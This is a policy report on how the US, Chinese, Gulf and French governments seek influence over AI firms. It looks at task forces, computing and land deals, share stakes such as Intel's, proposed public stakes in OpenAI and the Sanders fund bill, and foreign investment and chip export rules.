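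On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. The Force will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton's job includes "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", as quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. The Force's report is due within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027 if the count starts with the announcement.

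A president cannot give a task force powers that Congress has not granted. The Force can gather information, settle disputes between agencies and recommend action, but to stop a release it would need, for example, the Commerce Department to write another letter. Clayton's position as intelligence director gives him influence over that decision but not the authority to make it.

The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. This task force comes closer to being able to compel companies, because prosecutors can investigate and charge them. It coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI and is its main contact with Clayton's group, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). But prosecutors need evidence that a firm broke an existing law, and releasing a powerful model is not a federal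 crime in itself. The department also asked the task force to advise on proposals that promote AI "without burdensome regulation".

### Is this soft nationalisation?

In 2024, Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis predicted the soft nationalisation of American AI firms, in which the government would respond to growing national security worries by adding measures such as limits on customers, rules for staff, early inspection and shareholdings. They expected full state ownership only as a last resort, partly because the government cares about some uses of AI much more than others, and partly because buying companies worth trillions of dollars would be extremely difficult. They also thought the government would not slow American AI development without an international agreement that included China.

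The events of 2026 match their list of measures well. The June order limited Anthropic's customers and staff, the executive order set up early inspection, and the Pentagon blacklisted a supplier over its contract terms. The government also bought shares in Intel, though not in a frontier AI developer. It did not take ownership of a model in any of these cases.

The prediction that government control would grow steadily fits events less well. Trump dropped the reporting duty for large training runs in January 2025, and that May his administration rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have put some model weights on the export control list. The June licence requirement lasted 18 days. The review period was cut from 90 days to 30 before anyone used it, and the September accord was voluntary. Government control over AI firms has risen and fallen with particular scares. Defenders of the thesis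 can reasonably reply that two years is a short test, and that Anthropic's promises outlasted the order that led to them.

Cheng and Katzke also describe a government that chooses measures to match its security needs. In June, officials used a barely applicable rule against one company after what Tech Policy Press calls a "frenzied process". A&O Shearman describes national security and anti-regulation factions within the administration. The government appears to lack stable rules, but some of its restraint was deliberate, since the executive order ruled out licensing and its opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation". The administration most likely wanted few permanent controls and improvised when a particular model alarmed it.

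The thesis is hard to disprove because almost any government measure counts as evidence for it. A more useful question is which powers the state has permanently gained. By late 2026, the clearest gain was inspection, since Anthropic had committed to earlier testing and other firms had a process for it. Firms still made their own decisions about releases and customers, except when officials were willing to stretch an old law.

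The legal barriers to full nationalisation may also be weaker than they look, because most of them come from the lack of a statute authorising it. If Congress believed that one firm's model could decide a war, it could restore the requisition power of 1950 with a short bill, and the firm could then dispute little except compensation.

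## What does a government gain by supplying computing power, land or capital?

A government that cannot lawfully take a firm's model can offer the firm something it wants and ask for rights in return. The US government owns some of the world's fastest computers and a lot of guarded land, and it can borrow more cheaply than any company. In 2025 and 2026 it used all three advantages in deals with AI and chip companies. Larger contributions did not reliably gain it more control.

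### Computing time: the Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the programme, which applies AI to research in fields such as fusion, materials and chip design. It connects the department's 17 national laboratories with companies and universities, according to *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026).

Its first new supercomputer, Lux, opened to scientists at Oak Ridge in November 2026. Hewlett Packard Enterprise built it with more than 4,000 AI chips from AMD, which also paid part of the cost, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. The Department of Energy put the public and private investment in Lux and a later machine, Discovery, at more than $1 billion but did not say how much each party was paying. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2025) also named Oracle's cloud business as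 a partner when it announced the two machines.

According to Jon Peddie Research, Oak Ridge National Laboratory provides the site and runs the machines, while the companies design, build and help finance them. Oak Ridge operates Lux on the department's behalf, but that does not establish who owns the hardware, which AMD helped to buy. Lux offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, where a node is one server with eight AI chips. Oak Ridge dedicates half of those hours to Genesis and reserves the rest for paid use. AMD will use some of that second half for development and testing and offer some to new partners.

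Lux is useful for science but small for frontier AI. Its peak speed in the 8-bit arithmetic common in AI is 20 exaflops, or 20 billion billion calculations per second. Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. At 40 percent of peak speed, the whole machine would need about a month to repeat that training. The public half of Lux could repeat it about five times a year. A model that needed a hundred times as much computing would occupy the public half for 20 years.

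Nvidia and Oracle have a larger project at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. In October 2025 they announced Equinox, with 10,000 Nvidia chips, for the first half of 2026, and Solstice, with 100,000, for later. Solstice would have half as many chips as xAI's Colossus had in early 2025. Solstice was not among the five fastest computers in the November 2026 Top500 ranking, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500*, but owners choose whether to enter, so its absence is only weak evidence about its progress. Oak Ridge expects its Discovery computer in 2028. HPE and Nvidia are to complete two machines at Los Alamos, Mission in 2027 and Vision in 2028, according to Bennet (2026), in *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory*.

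AI firms supply models as well as chips. In July 2026 the Energy Department showed a recorded demonstration of a platform that lets researchers choose a commercial model and gives them a digital key to use it, without a separate purchase, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. By November the programme had started 297 projects, and its partners had contributed $2.5 billion in computing and technology, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. That figure is hard to compare with cash because a firm can value donated computing time at its list price.

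The project teams usually own what they invent, and the government gets the right to use it. A researcher who gets an access key to a commercial model doesn't receive a copy of the weights or any say over the next version.

The state's main control right in this case is hosting. It decides who gets the public half of Lux and for which projects, and it could attach conditions. For instance, it might give a start-up three months on Solstice only if government scientists could test the resulting model before release. Such a condition would influence universities and small companies that have no alternative, but OpenAI or Google could decline because they have far more computing power of their own.

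### Land and electricity

Federal sites offer firms space, security and sometimes a good connection to the power grid. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for private data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Savannah River in South Carolina and a former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky. That October the Air Force invited proposals for about 3,100 acres at five bases, with leases of up to 50 years. Under both programmes the developer pays for construction and operation and generally keeps the building and the chips.

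The law on leasing military land, 10 U.S.C. 2667, requires the tenant to pay at least fair market value, in cash or in kind. Payment in kind could be a backup power supply for the base or, in principle, computing time. The law also lets the military revoke a lease at any time, unless the secretary decides that omitting this right from the lease would serve national defence or the public interest. Lenders would be unlikely to finance a data centre worth billions on land that the military could take back at any time, so developers have a strong reason to ask for that exception. If they get it, the government loses its strongest right as a landlord.

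Land is also a tiny part of the cost. At a hypothetical price of $50,000 an acre, a 500-acre site would cost $25 million, less than 0.4 percent of Colossus's estimated $7 billion cost. Firms care much more about getting electricity and permits a year earlier, so a government that can speed these up can ask for more than rent.

President Biden issued an order on AI infrastructure in January 2025 that required developers leasing federal sites to assess the national security implications of the models they built there. The leases would have given the government a right to inspect models it had neither bought nor paid to train. President Trump revoked the order that July and replaced it with one that focused on faster permits and included no similar duty to assess models.

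When a data centre is inside a military base, soldiers control who can enter it, which gives the state an advantage that no lease spells out. In peacetime this mainly protects the model weights from theft, but in a crisis the firm might have to argue in court for access to its own servers.

### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, the heads of OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and Oracle stood beside Trump at the White House and announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion over four years on American data centres for OpenAI. They promised to start on $100 billion immediately. The first shareholders were to be the three companies and MGX, a state-backed investment company from Abu Dhabi. The US government put in no money and took no shares, so Abu Dhabi was the only government with a stake in the venture at its launch.

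The actual spending is much harder to determine than the headline figure, partly because different companies pay for the land, the buildings and the chips. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe and its investors had raised about $15 billion in debt and equity by May 2025. Oracle reportedly planned to buy about $40 billion of Nvidia chips for the site. In September 2025 the partners named five more American sites and said that their plans exceeded $400 billion over three years, though most of that money had not yet been spent. Adding up the companies' announcements would also count some spending twice, because Oracle pays to equip a data centre and OpenAI then promises to pay Oracle rent for the same machines.

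Trump offered to use emergency declarations to help Stargate get electricity, and federal policy on permits and chip tariffs affects the cost of building it. But this help gave the government no claim on the computers, and OpenAI decides what to train on them. The government got fewer rights from Stargate than from the Genesis Mission's computers, although Stargate's launch was more impressive.

### The Intel shares

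In August 2025, the US government agreed to take a 9.9 percent stake in Intel for $8.9 billion. It had already awarded Intel this money, $5.7 billion in grants for chip factories and $3.2 billion under a programme to make secure chips for the Pentagon. The deal turned these promised subsidies into shares at $20.47 each, below the market price.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a report to the US securities regulator, sets out the voting terms. The Commerce Department, which holds the shares, must vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against any others. It may vote freely only in a few cases, such as on a proposal that would breach the agreement or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. The department has no board seat and no special right to information.

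In some ways, the deal left the state with less control than the grants had. Intel's second *Form 8-K* (2025) on the deal lists conditions that the department dropped, including project milestones, most workforce rules and a share of the cash flow from successful projects. The department can no longer withhold the next payment if a factory runs late. Limits on Intel's expansion in certain foreign countries remain.

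The deal's strongest term is a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a fixed price. If Intel's share of its own foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent within five years, the government can buy up to 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. The government's existing stake was worth about $41 billion in October 2026, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, which implies a price of roughly $95 a share. At that price, the warrant would give the government shares worth about $18 billion more than it paid for them. This gives Intel's other shareholders a strong financial reason to keep the factories, even though the government never votes on the question.

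The government's stake in Intel has done very well as an investment. It was worth as much as $61 billion before the price fell, and even $41 billion is more than four times the purchase price. But the government's influence over Intel didn't come from owning shares. According to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign days before he announced the deal, when the government owned no shares in the company.

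### Proposals for AI firms

OpenAI itself raised the idea of a government stake. Sam Altman, its chief executive, first took it to the Trump administration in early 2025, and in April 2026 the company proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in AI's growth. On 5 June, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026).

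A month later, the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested giving the US government 5 percent of OpenAI. According to a summary of the report by Avcioglu (2026), *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*, other leading American developers would give up the same share, and a government fund would hold all the stakes. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* says the companies would donate the shares, so taxpayers would pay nothing. It was unclear whether any other firm would agree.

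The administration has not settled on a plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the shares to fund savings accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund (TAG24, *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*). Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in the company. In an interview with TIME on 28 September, Trump ruled out nationalising the AI firms. Asked why the government did not take shares in them as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). By December, the government had announced no stake in any of the three firms he named in June.

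Senator Bernie Sanders went much further. On 18 June he introduced a bill to put half the shares of large AI companies into a public fund through a one-time tax paid in stock. TAG24 gave it virtually no chance of passing. The bill expires with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will control the next Congress, so Sanders may find more support if he tries again, but the president could veto a new bill.

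### What 5 percent of OpenAI would buy

A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation investors gave the company in March 2026, or about $125 for each of some 340 million Americans. This is a value on paper, based on the price investors paid in one funding round. If OpenAI issued new shares to create the stake, it would need about 5.3 for every 100 that already exist, and every other owner's share would shrink by 5 percent.

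The government would receive cash only if OpenAI paid a dividend or the government sold shares. OpenAI still loses money and needs enormous sums for computers, so it is unlikely to pay dividends soon. If it eventually paid out $20 billion a year, the government would get $1 billion, or about $3 per American.

Ordinary shareholders normally influence what a company trains only indirectly. They elect directors, who appoint the managers who choose the training runs, customers and release dates. An owner with 5 percent can be outvoted by the others. Even a much larger stake in OpenAI would not give its holder control, because under the structure the company adopted in October 2025, a non-profit foundation appoints the board. Microsoft held about 27 percent at that point, but its rights to use OpenAI's models come from a separate contract.

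The government would need extra terms to gain control rights, and it has already used or considered some of them elsewhere.

| Extra term | What the state could do | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Right to information | See training plans and safety tests early | The Intel deal excludes it |
| Board seat | Question managers and vote, though the other directors could outvote it | Sanders's bill |
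| Golden share, a special share with a veto | Block listed decisions, such as a release or a sale of the weights | US Steel, for some corporate decisions |
| Conditional warrant | Make a listed decision costly for the other owners | Intel's foundry business |
| Licence to use the technology | Run the model on its own servers, if the firm must deliver the weights | Genesis inventions, without any duty to deliver weights |

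A government doesn't need to own 5 percent of the company to get any of these terms. One golden share could carry the veto, and a purchase contract could include the licence. If Altman's proposal is a donation of ordinary shares with no such terms, OpenAI would keep almost all of its control over its models.

### How the Sanders bill would work

Sanders's bill in the U.S. Senate, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would change who runs the companies. It covers firms that take in more than $200 million a year from AI, including data centres, AI chips and models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Each company would issue as many new shares as it already has and give them to a public fund, which would then own half the company. A company with other businesses, such as Google, would first have to separate its AI business.

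A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would choose its members, with Senate approval, from lists that congressional leaders submit, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commission would place as many directors on each board as its votes allowed. These directors could pursue public safety or workers' welfare even at the expense of profits, and nobody could sue them for it. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal that needs a majority, but it could not pass one alone.

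*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, quotes him as saying that Americans must be able to slow AI down. The bill might make this difficult, because it forbids the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate the conduct of competing firms. If the commission blocked a risky training run at OpenAI, it might not be allowed to block a similar one at Anthropic as part of the same plan, and neither firm would want to stop alone.

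The other provision would require a company that issued new shares to give the fund an equal number for free. Suppose a firm with 200 shares is worth $200 billion and an investor pays $10 billion for 10 new ones. The fund also gets 10, so the firm now has 220 shares and is worth $210 billion. The investor's 10 shares are worth about $9.5 billion. Investors would ask for a lower price to compensate, and a firm that raises money every few months would have to accept that lower price each time.

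The promised payments are uncertain too. Sanders estimates the fund at $7 trillion and wants to distribute 5 percent of its value each year, or $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 per American. Under the bill, payments must not require the fund to sell shares. Most of the cash would therefore have to come from dividends, and several of these companies pay none.

### Should the public own part of these companies?

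Supporters want the public to share in the gains. If AI replaces much of human work, income will move from wages to the owners of AI companies, and most people own little or no part of those companies. Sanders adds that the models depend on books, code and conversations that the public produced. That is a reason for the companies to pay, but a fund for all citizens would not specifically compensate the writers whose books they used.

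The government could instead rely on taxes. It already takes 21 percent of corporate profits without owning shares, a bigger claim than Altman's 5 percent. But a company can grow very valuable for years before it reports a taxable profit, and a shareholder owns part of that growth from the start. Shares therefore seem better if the public wants to benefit early, while a tax seems better if it wants cash.

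Sanders also argues that the public needs "a significant seat at the table", as quoted in AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). Opponents can answer that legislation already gives the state a stronger tool, but this reply is less convincing because Congress has passed no laws for frontier models. A government-appointed director who hears about a model six months before release could object much earlier and more calmly than officials did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. This argument supports board seats and information rights, but not a passive stake like the one in Intel.

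Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects that the government should be a neutral referee, without a stake in the teams. If a safety order cut OpenAI's value by 10 percent, a 5 percent public stake would lose about $4.3 billion. Defenders can reply that this is small in a federal budget of trillions, and that the Treasury already loses tax revenue when it restricts a profitable company. But falling tax revenue rarely makes headlines, whereas Trump boasted to TIME about what Intel had earned. A president who treats the share price as a personal success may hesitate to lower it.

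The government may also favour companies in which it owns a stake. It buys models, approves exports and decides which firms get early access to federal sites, so it has many chances to help them. Altman's plan for equal stakes in all the leading developers would remove the reason to prefer OpenAI to Anthropic, but it would give the state a reason to protect both from newcomers and from free models that anyone can download. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, limits this problem by owning no more than 10 percent of any listed company.

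An independent manager with published votes, as in Sanders's bill, would probably reduce favouritism more than a limit on size. The current administration has no such manager, and no law sets one up. DeHaven calls the administration's portfolio improvised and notes that Congress never approved it. Intel warned its shareholders that a court or Congress could still void the deal. Trump said in November that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. He personally owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, which the White House says outside institutions manage for him.

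## How do other countries work with AI firms?

In June 2026, a Chinese state fund bought shares in DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose cheap models had caused American technology shares to fall in early 2025. The US government has not yet bought shares in a frontier AI developer. A state fund in the United Arab Emirates has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The French army buys models from the start-up Mistral, and South Korea is running a contest to choose who will build its national model.

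China has strong AI developers and wants to keep them. The Gulf states have money and electricity but import nearly everything else they need for AI development. France and South Korea are trying to keep at least one capable developer of their own.

### State money in DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot

DeepSeek refused outside capital for years and relied on money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. It later sought outside investment because it needed more computing power and wanted to offer its staff better benefits, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. The first round raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), of which Liang reportedly supplied 20 billion.

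Most investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, without voting rights, and keep their money there for five years. The exception was China's state AI investment fund. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that the fund bought its shares directly and can vote them. It can also sell them at any time, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*. These terms come from Reuters, which could not independently verify them, and DeepSeek never announced the round. But a luggage maker that had invested through another fund told the stock exchange that the fund paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265 percent of DeepSeek. That implies a value of 351 billion yuan, or roughly $52 billion, which fits the reported price.

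The size of the state fund's holding is not public. If it had put in 10 billion yuan, it would own a little under 3 percent, and Liang could always outvote it. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, therefore treats the deal as a victory for the founder. Still, a direct shareholder in a Chinese company can normally read its accounts and meeting minutes, while investors in Liang's partnership may not be able to. The US government owns 9.9 percent of Intel but has to vote with the board on most matters, so the Chinese fund may have better terms with a smaller stake.

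More state money followed in October 2026, when some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a DeepSeek funding round of nearly $16 billion, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. It is not publicly known whether they also got voting rights.

Zhipu, a Beijing developer, took state money much earlier. In March 2025 alone, city-owned investment companies from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested about 1.8 billion yuan in it. City funds usually want offices and jobs in return and have little reason to care which model the firm trains next. Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, grew mainly on private money, especially from the internet company Alibaba.

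China's national AI fund is modest by the industry's standards. It started in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan for the whole sector. A month later, Alibaba said it would spend 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years.

### Control without ownership

Chinese officials can influence a firm without buying a large part of it. One way is through a special management share, a stake of about 1 percent that comes with unusual rights. In 2021 a state-owned company bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which holds licences for its news and video apps, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The stake gives the state a say over content, officials' main concern at the time. There is no public evidence that the state holds such a share in DeepSeek or Moonshot.

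Chinese law also gives the state strong control over the release of AI models. Rules from 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and file its model with regulators before it offers a chatbot that could shape public opinion in China. Regulators mainly check whether the chatbot's answers contain forbidden political content. The rules do not cover models that a firm uses only internally, so they give officials little information about the strongest unreleased systems, a gap that US officials share.

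For emergencies, China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work, and its National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property. The comparable American power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. A Chinese company ordered to hand over its model weights would be unlikely to block the order in court.

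The Cairo Review argues that Beijing has less need to nationalise because it has so many other tools. The Review prefers the term "state steering", which includes procurement, technical standards, state-built computing centres and partnerships with state-owned enterprises. It expects harder measures if an indispensable lab resists guidance, if war threatens over Taiwan, or if an American lab crosses a dangerous threshold first. Even then, it expects tighter licensing and compulsory access before any change of ownership, because a seized lab could lose its best researchers and fall behind.

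Official texts mostly support this reading. The Private Economy Promotion Law of 2025 promises private firms a lasting place in the economy. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of the same year sets targets of 70 percent penetration for AI agents and devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These are targets for using AI rather than for building the most capable model. The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan adds state purchases of computing services and government evaluation of models. Such plans are better evidence of officials' goals than of companies' behavior.

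### From state laboratories to start-ups

The Chinese state paid for some of the early work on large models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the science ministry and the city government founded in 2018, presented Wu Dao 2.0 in June 2021. The model had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, but this comparison makes it look stronger than it was because it used only some of them for any one answer.

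Wu Dao probably mattered more for the people who worked on it than for how well it performed. Tang Jie, who led the work, also co-founded Zhipu, and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, contributed to it. SAGE had similarly trained programmers for the American computer industry. State laboratories in Shanghai and Shenzhen still publish models and run large computers, but the Chinese models most used abroad come from companies.

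Chinese officials did not foresee which companies would become the country's leading developers of language models. In 2017 the science ministry named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech firm iFlytek as national leaders in particular fields of AI, and assigned Alibaba to work on urban traffic and management. Alibaba later became a leading developer of language models, but not because of that assignment. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two other leading developers, were founded only in 2023.

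### What the Chinese army buys

China's military-civil fusion, a national strategy since 2015, aims to remove the barriers between civilian and defence industries so that the army can use commercial technology. Procurement records show a more mixed picture than American officials sometimes give when they describe the strategy as if every Chinese company already worked for the army.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined nearly 350 contracts for AI equipment that the Chinese army and state defence companies awarded in 2020. Most of the suppliers were private technology firms, many of them only a few years old. CSET's 2025 study covered 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and their institutes were still the leading suppliers, but most of the organisations that won at least two contracts were companies that reported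 no state ownership. Both studies relied on public notices, so they would miss secret contracts, which are probably more important.

A supplier of AI equipment may sell cameras or drone software rather than a frontier model. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs are deeply involved in the military-industrial complex, and contrasts this with Anthropic engineers who worked inside the National Security Agency. But in January 2025 the US government put the Chinese lab Zhipu on its export blacklist, saying it had helped modernise the Chinese military, which Zhipu denied.

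DeepSeek's case is harder to classify because the Chinese army can use its models without dealing with the company. In October 2025, Reuters reported that army units had mentioned the models in a dozen tenders that year. DeepSeek publishes its weights under a licence that allows practically any use, so a defence contractor can download them for free, install them on a secret network and adapt them without telling the company. A dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance and weapons could not arise, because DeepSeek has no contract in which to set limits and cannot switch off a model running on someone else's servers.

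This also weakens the tenders as evidence of a partnership. They show that the army wanted to use DeepSeek's models. Showing that DeepSeek works for the army would require evidence of paid engineering help or of a version that the public cannot download.

### Researchers and chips

Chinese officials have tightened their control over AI researchers and entrepreneurs. News reports in early 2025 said that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports and that authorities had advised prominent AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. A researcher who cannot travel is less likely to join an American competitor or reveal how a model works. But the restrictions may also lead some of the best students to leave China before they learn anything sensitive.

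The US and Chinese governments both limit which chips Chinese firms can use. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed US policy somewhat by moving certain chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Beijing wants Chinese firms to buy Chinese chips, and Reuters reported in late 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic ones.

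The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips. Training kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the model. DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, also runs on Huawei chips, but this does not show which chips it was trained on. If the report is right, officials could push a leading company into an expensive experiment, but the company could still abandon it when it failed.

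Chinese firms have also rented American chips in other countries. The US government began to restrict this in November 2026. A new rule requires a licence if a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company headquartered in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, based on their published speed. The limit also applies to chips that a data centre already owns. The rule also covers middlemen who train models on a Chinese company's behalf, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

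### Does the Chinese state direct these firms?

The argument that the state directs AI firms rests mainly on officials' power over them. Officials can block a public launch, influence which chips a firm buys, keep its researchers in the country and, in an emergency, take what they need. A company that knows this may do what officials want without being asked, so there would be no order for outsiders to see.

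The order of events favours the other view. DeepSeek used a hedge fund's money to train the models that made it famous, and the state fund invested about 17 months after the most famous one was released. Liang told investors that he would put basic research ahead of profit and keep publishing his models, a plan that serves his own aims at least as well as any ministry's. The state laboratories started with more money and staff, but private firms overtook them.

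In China, private firms probably choose what to build, while the state limits how they do it and decides what they may offer at home. This is weaker control than many American officials assume, but it could quickly become much stronger because the laws are already in place. The state investors who joined DeepSeek in 2026 may also change how much control the state has over the company. If DeepSeek stopped publishing its best weights and supplied them to state bodies first, that would be good evidence that the state was directing it, especially if its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had recently said he intended to do the opposite.

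### Capital and electricity for chips

Gulf states often own or control the AI firms they work with. MGX is an Abu Dhabi investment company that specialises in AI. G42 develops AI systems and data centres, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser. Microsoft and the American investor Silver Lake own part of G42. Saudi Arabia's equivalent, Humain, belongs to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund.

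The Gulf fund MGX co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026 and has also backed OpenAI and xAI, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026). These investments bring profits and good contacts but no obvious control over the models. When Anthropic filed to go public in October, no Gulf investor held the 5 percent that would have required disclosure. But a stake just under 5 percent would be worth almost $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation some investors expected, so a Gulf fund could still be an important source of money.

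The Gulf states cannot freely buy the best AI chips because the US government decides who gets them. In November 2025, it allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (Khaleej Times, 2025) reports that G42 had to run its chips under a security and compliance system that the US Commerce Department approved. G42's chief executive also said the company would match what it builds at home with construction in the United States.

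The UAE then got much better terms. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets the UAE government, G42 and G42's cloud company, Core42, receive advanced chips without a licence from July 2026. Eight American firms, including OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, may also receive them without a licence for their projects there. The rule cites the UAE's help in the war with Iran. An American export officer in the UAE works with local authorities to stop chips from being diverted.

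But G42's and Core42's status ends on 6 April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" or get new approval. Export lawyers had never seen such a condition and do not know what would satisfy it, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Becoming a US company could mean changing the registration address or selling a majority stake. A real change of ownership would hurt G42's business, because it sells foreign governments computing beyond the reach of American law. An American company must hand over data under a US warrant wherever the data is stored.

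The UAE has some leverage of its own because it hosts American forces and has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, money it could put elsewhere. An Abu Dhabi company also bought 49 percent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture. Democrats have questioned whether the purchase influenced the chip approvals. Before the midterm elections, they said they would investigate if they won Congress, and they won it.

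### Stargate UAE

The largest project to come out of this exchange is a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the two countries' presidents unveiled in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such project outside the United States. One gigawatt of the campus is Stargate UAE, which G42 is building for OpenAI. OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it, with Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners.

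The first phase of Humain's latest programme with Nvidia needs 14 megawatts for about 6,000 chips. At that rate, the 35,000 chips that Washington approved for G42 in 2025 would use about 82 megawatts, or 8 percent of Stargate UAE's one-gigawatt capacity. The full gigawatt could power about 430,000 chips, so the project depends on the July rule, or something like it, surviving for years. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, notes that the whole campus could draw as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand.

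El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reports that the first 200 megawatts were almost complete by October 2026, and quotes an executive who says work never stopped during the war. But attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and Amazon said in September that it could not restore data that customers had stored only in one of its zones there.

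Stan (2026) reports in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* that after Iran named the campus as a target, planners decided to replace it with smaller, hardened sites in different places. This makes the data centres harder to destroy but less suitable for training a very large model, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly and long distances slow this down. Smaller sites still work well for answering users' questions.

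If the UAE and OpenAI fell out, the UAE could cut the data centre's electricity or send in soldiers, and OpenAI could not prevent it. But the UAE could use this physical control only once, because G42 would probably lose its supply of new chips and spare parts, and the chips it already had would not give it OpenAI's next model. The US government could also stop deliveries without OpenAI's help. In November, President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres abroad, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026).

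Saudi Arabia's position is weaker because Humain has no standing exemption and relies on a licence that Washington can revoke. Humain aims to have more than six gigawatts of data centres by 2034, but its latest programme with Nvidia covers 84 megawatts (1.4 percent of that). Its planned campus at Neom has one customer so far, the Dutch cloud company Nebius, which signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts from late 2027 (Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*).

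### France and Mistral

France's armed forces have better access to a commercial model than the Pentagon has under the published American agreements. In December 2025 the defence ministry awarded a framework agreement to Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023. It covers the armed forces and several public research bodies, which can use Mistral's models and have its staff adapt them with military data. The models run on French infrastructure, so the ministry could probably keep using them during a dispute with the company. The ministry did not announce a price and has said little about results.

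The ministry's AI agency, which manages the agreement, has a total budget of about €300 million a year. In September 2025, Mistral raised €1.7 billion in a single funding round, including €1.3 billion from ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. Like the Pentagon, the army is therefore a customer of a company that others finance, though France's public investment bank also holds some of Mistral's shares.

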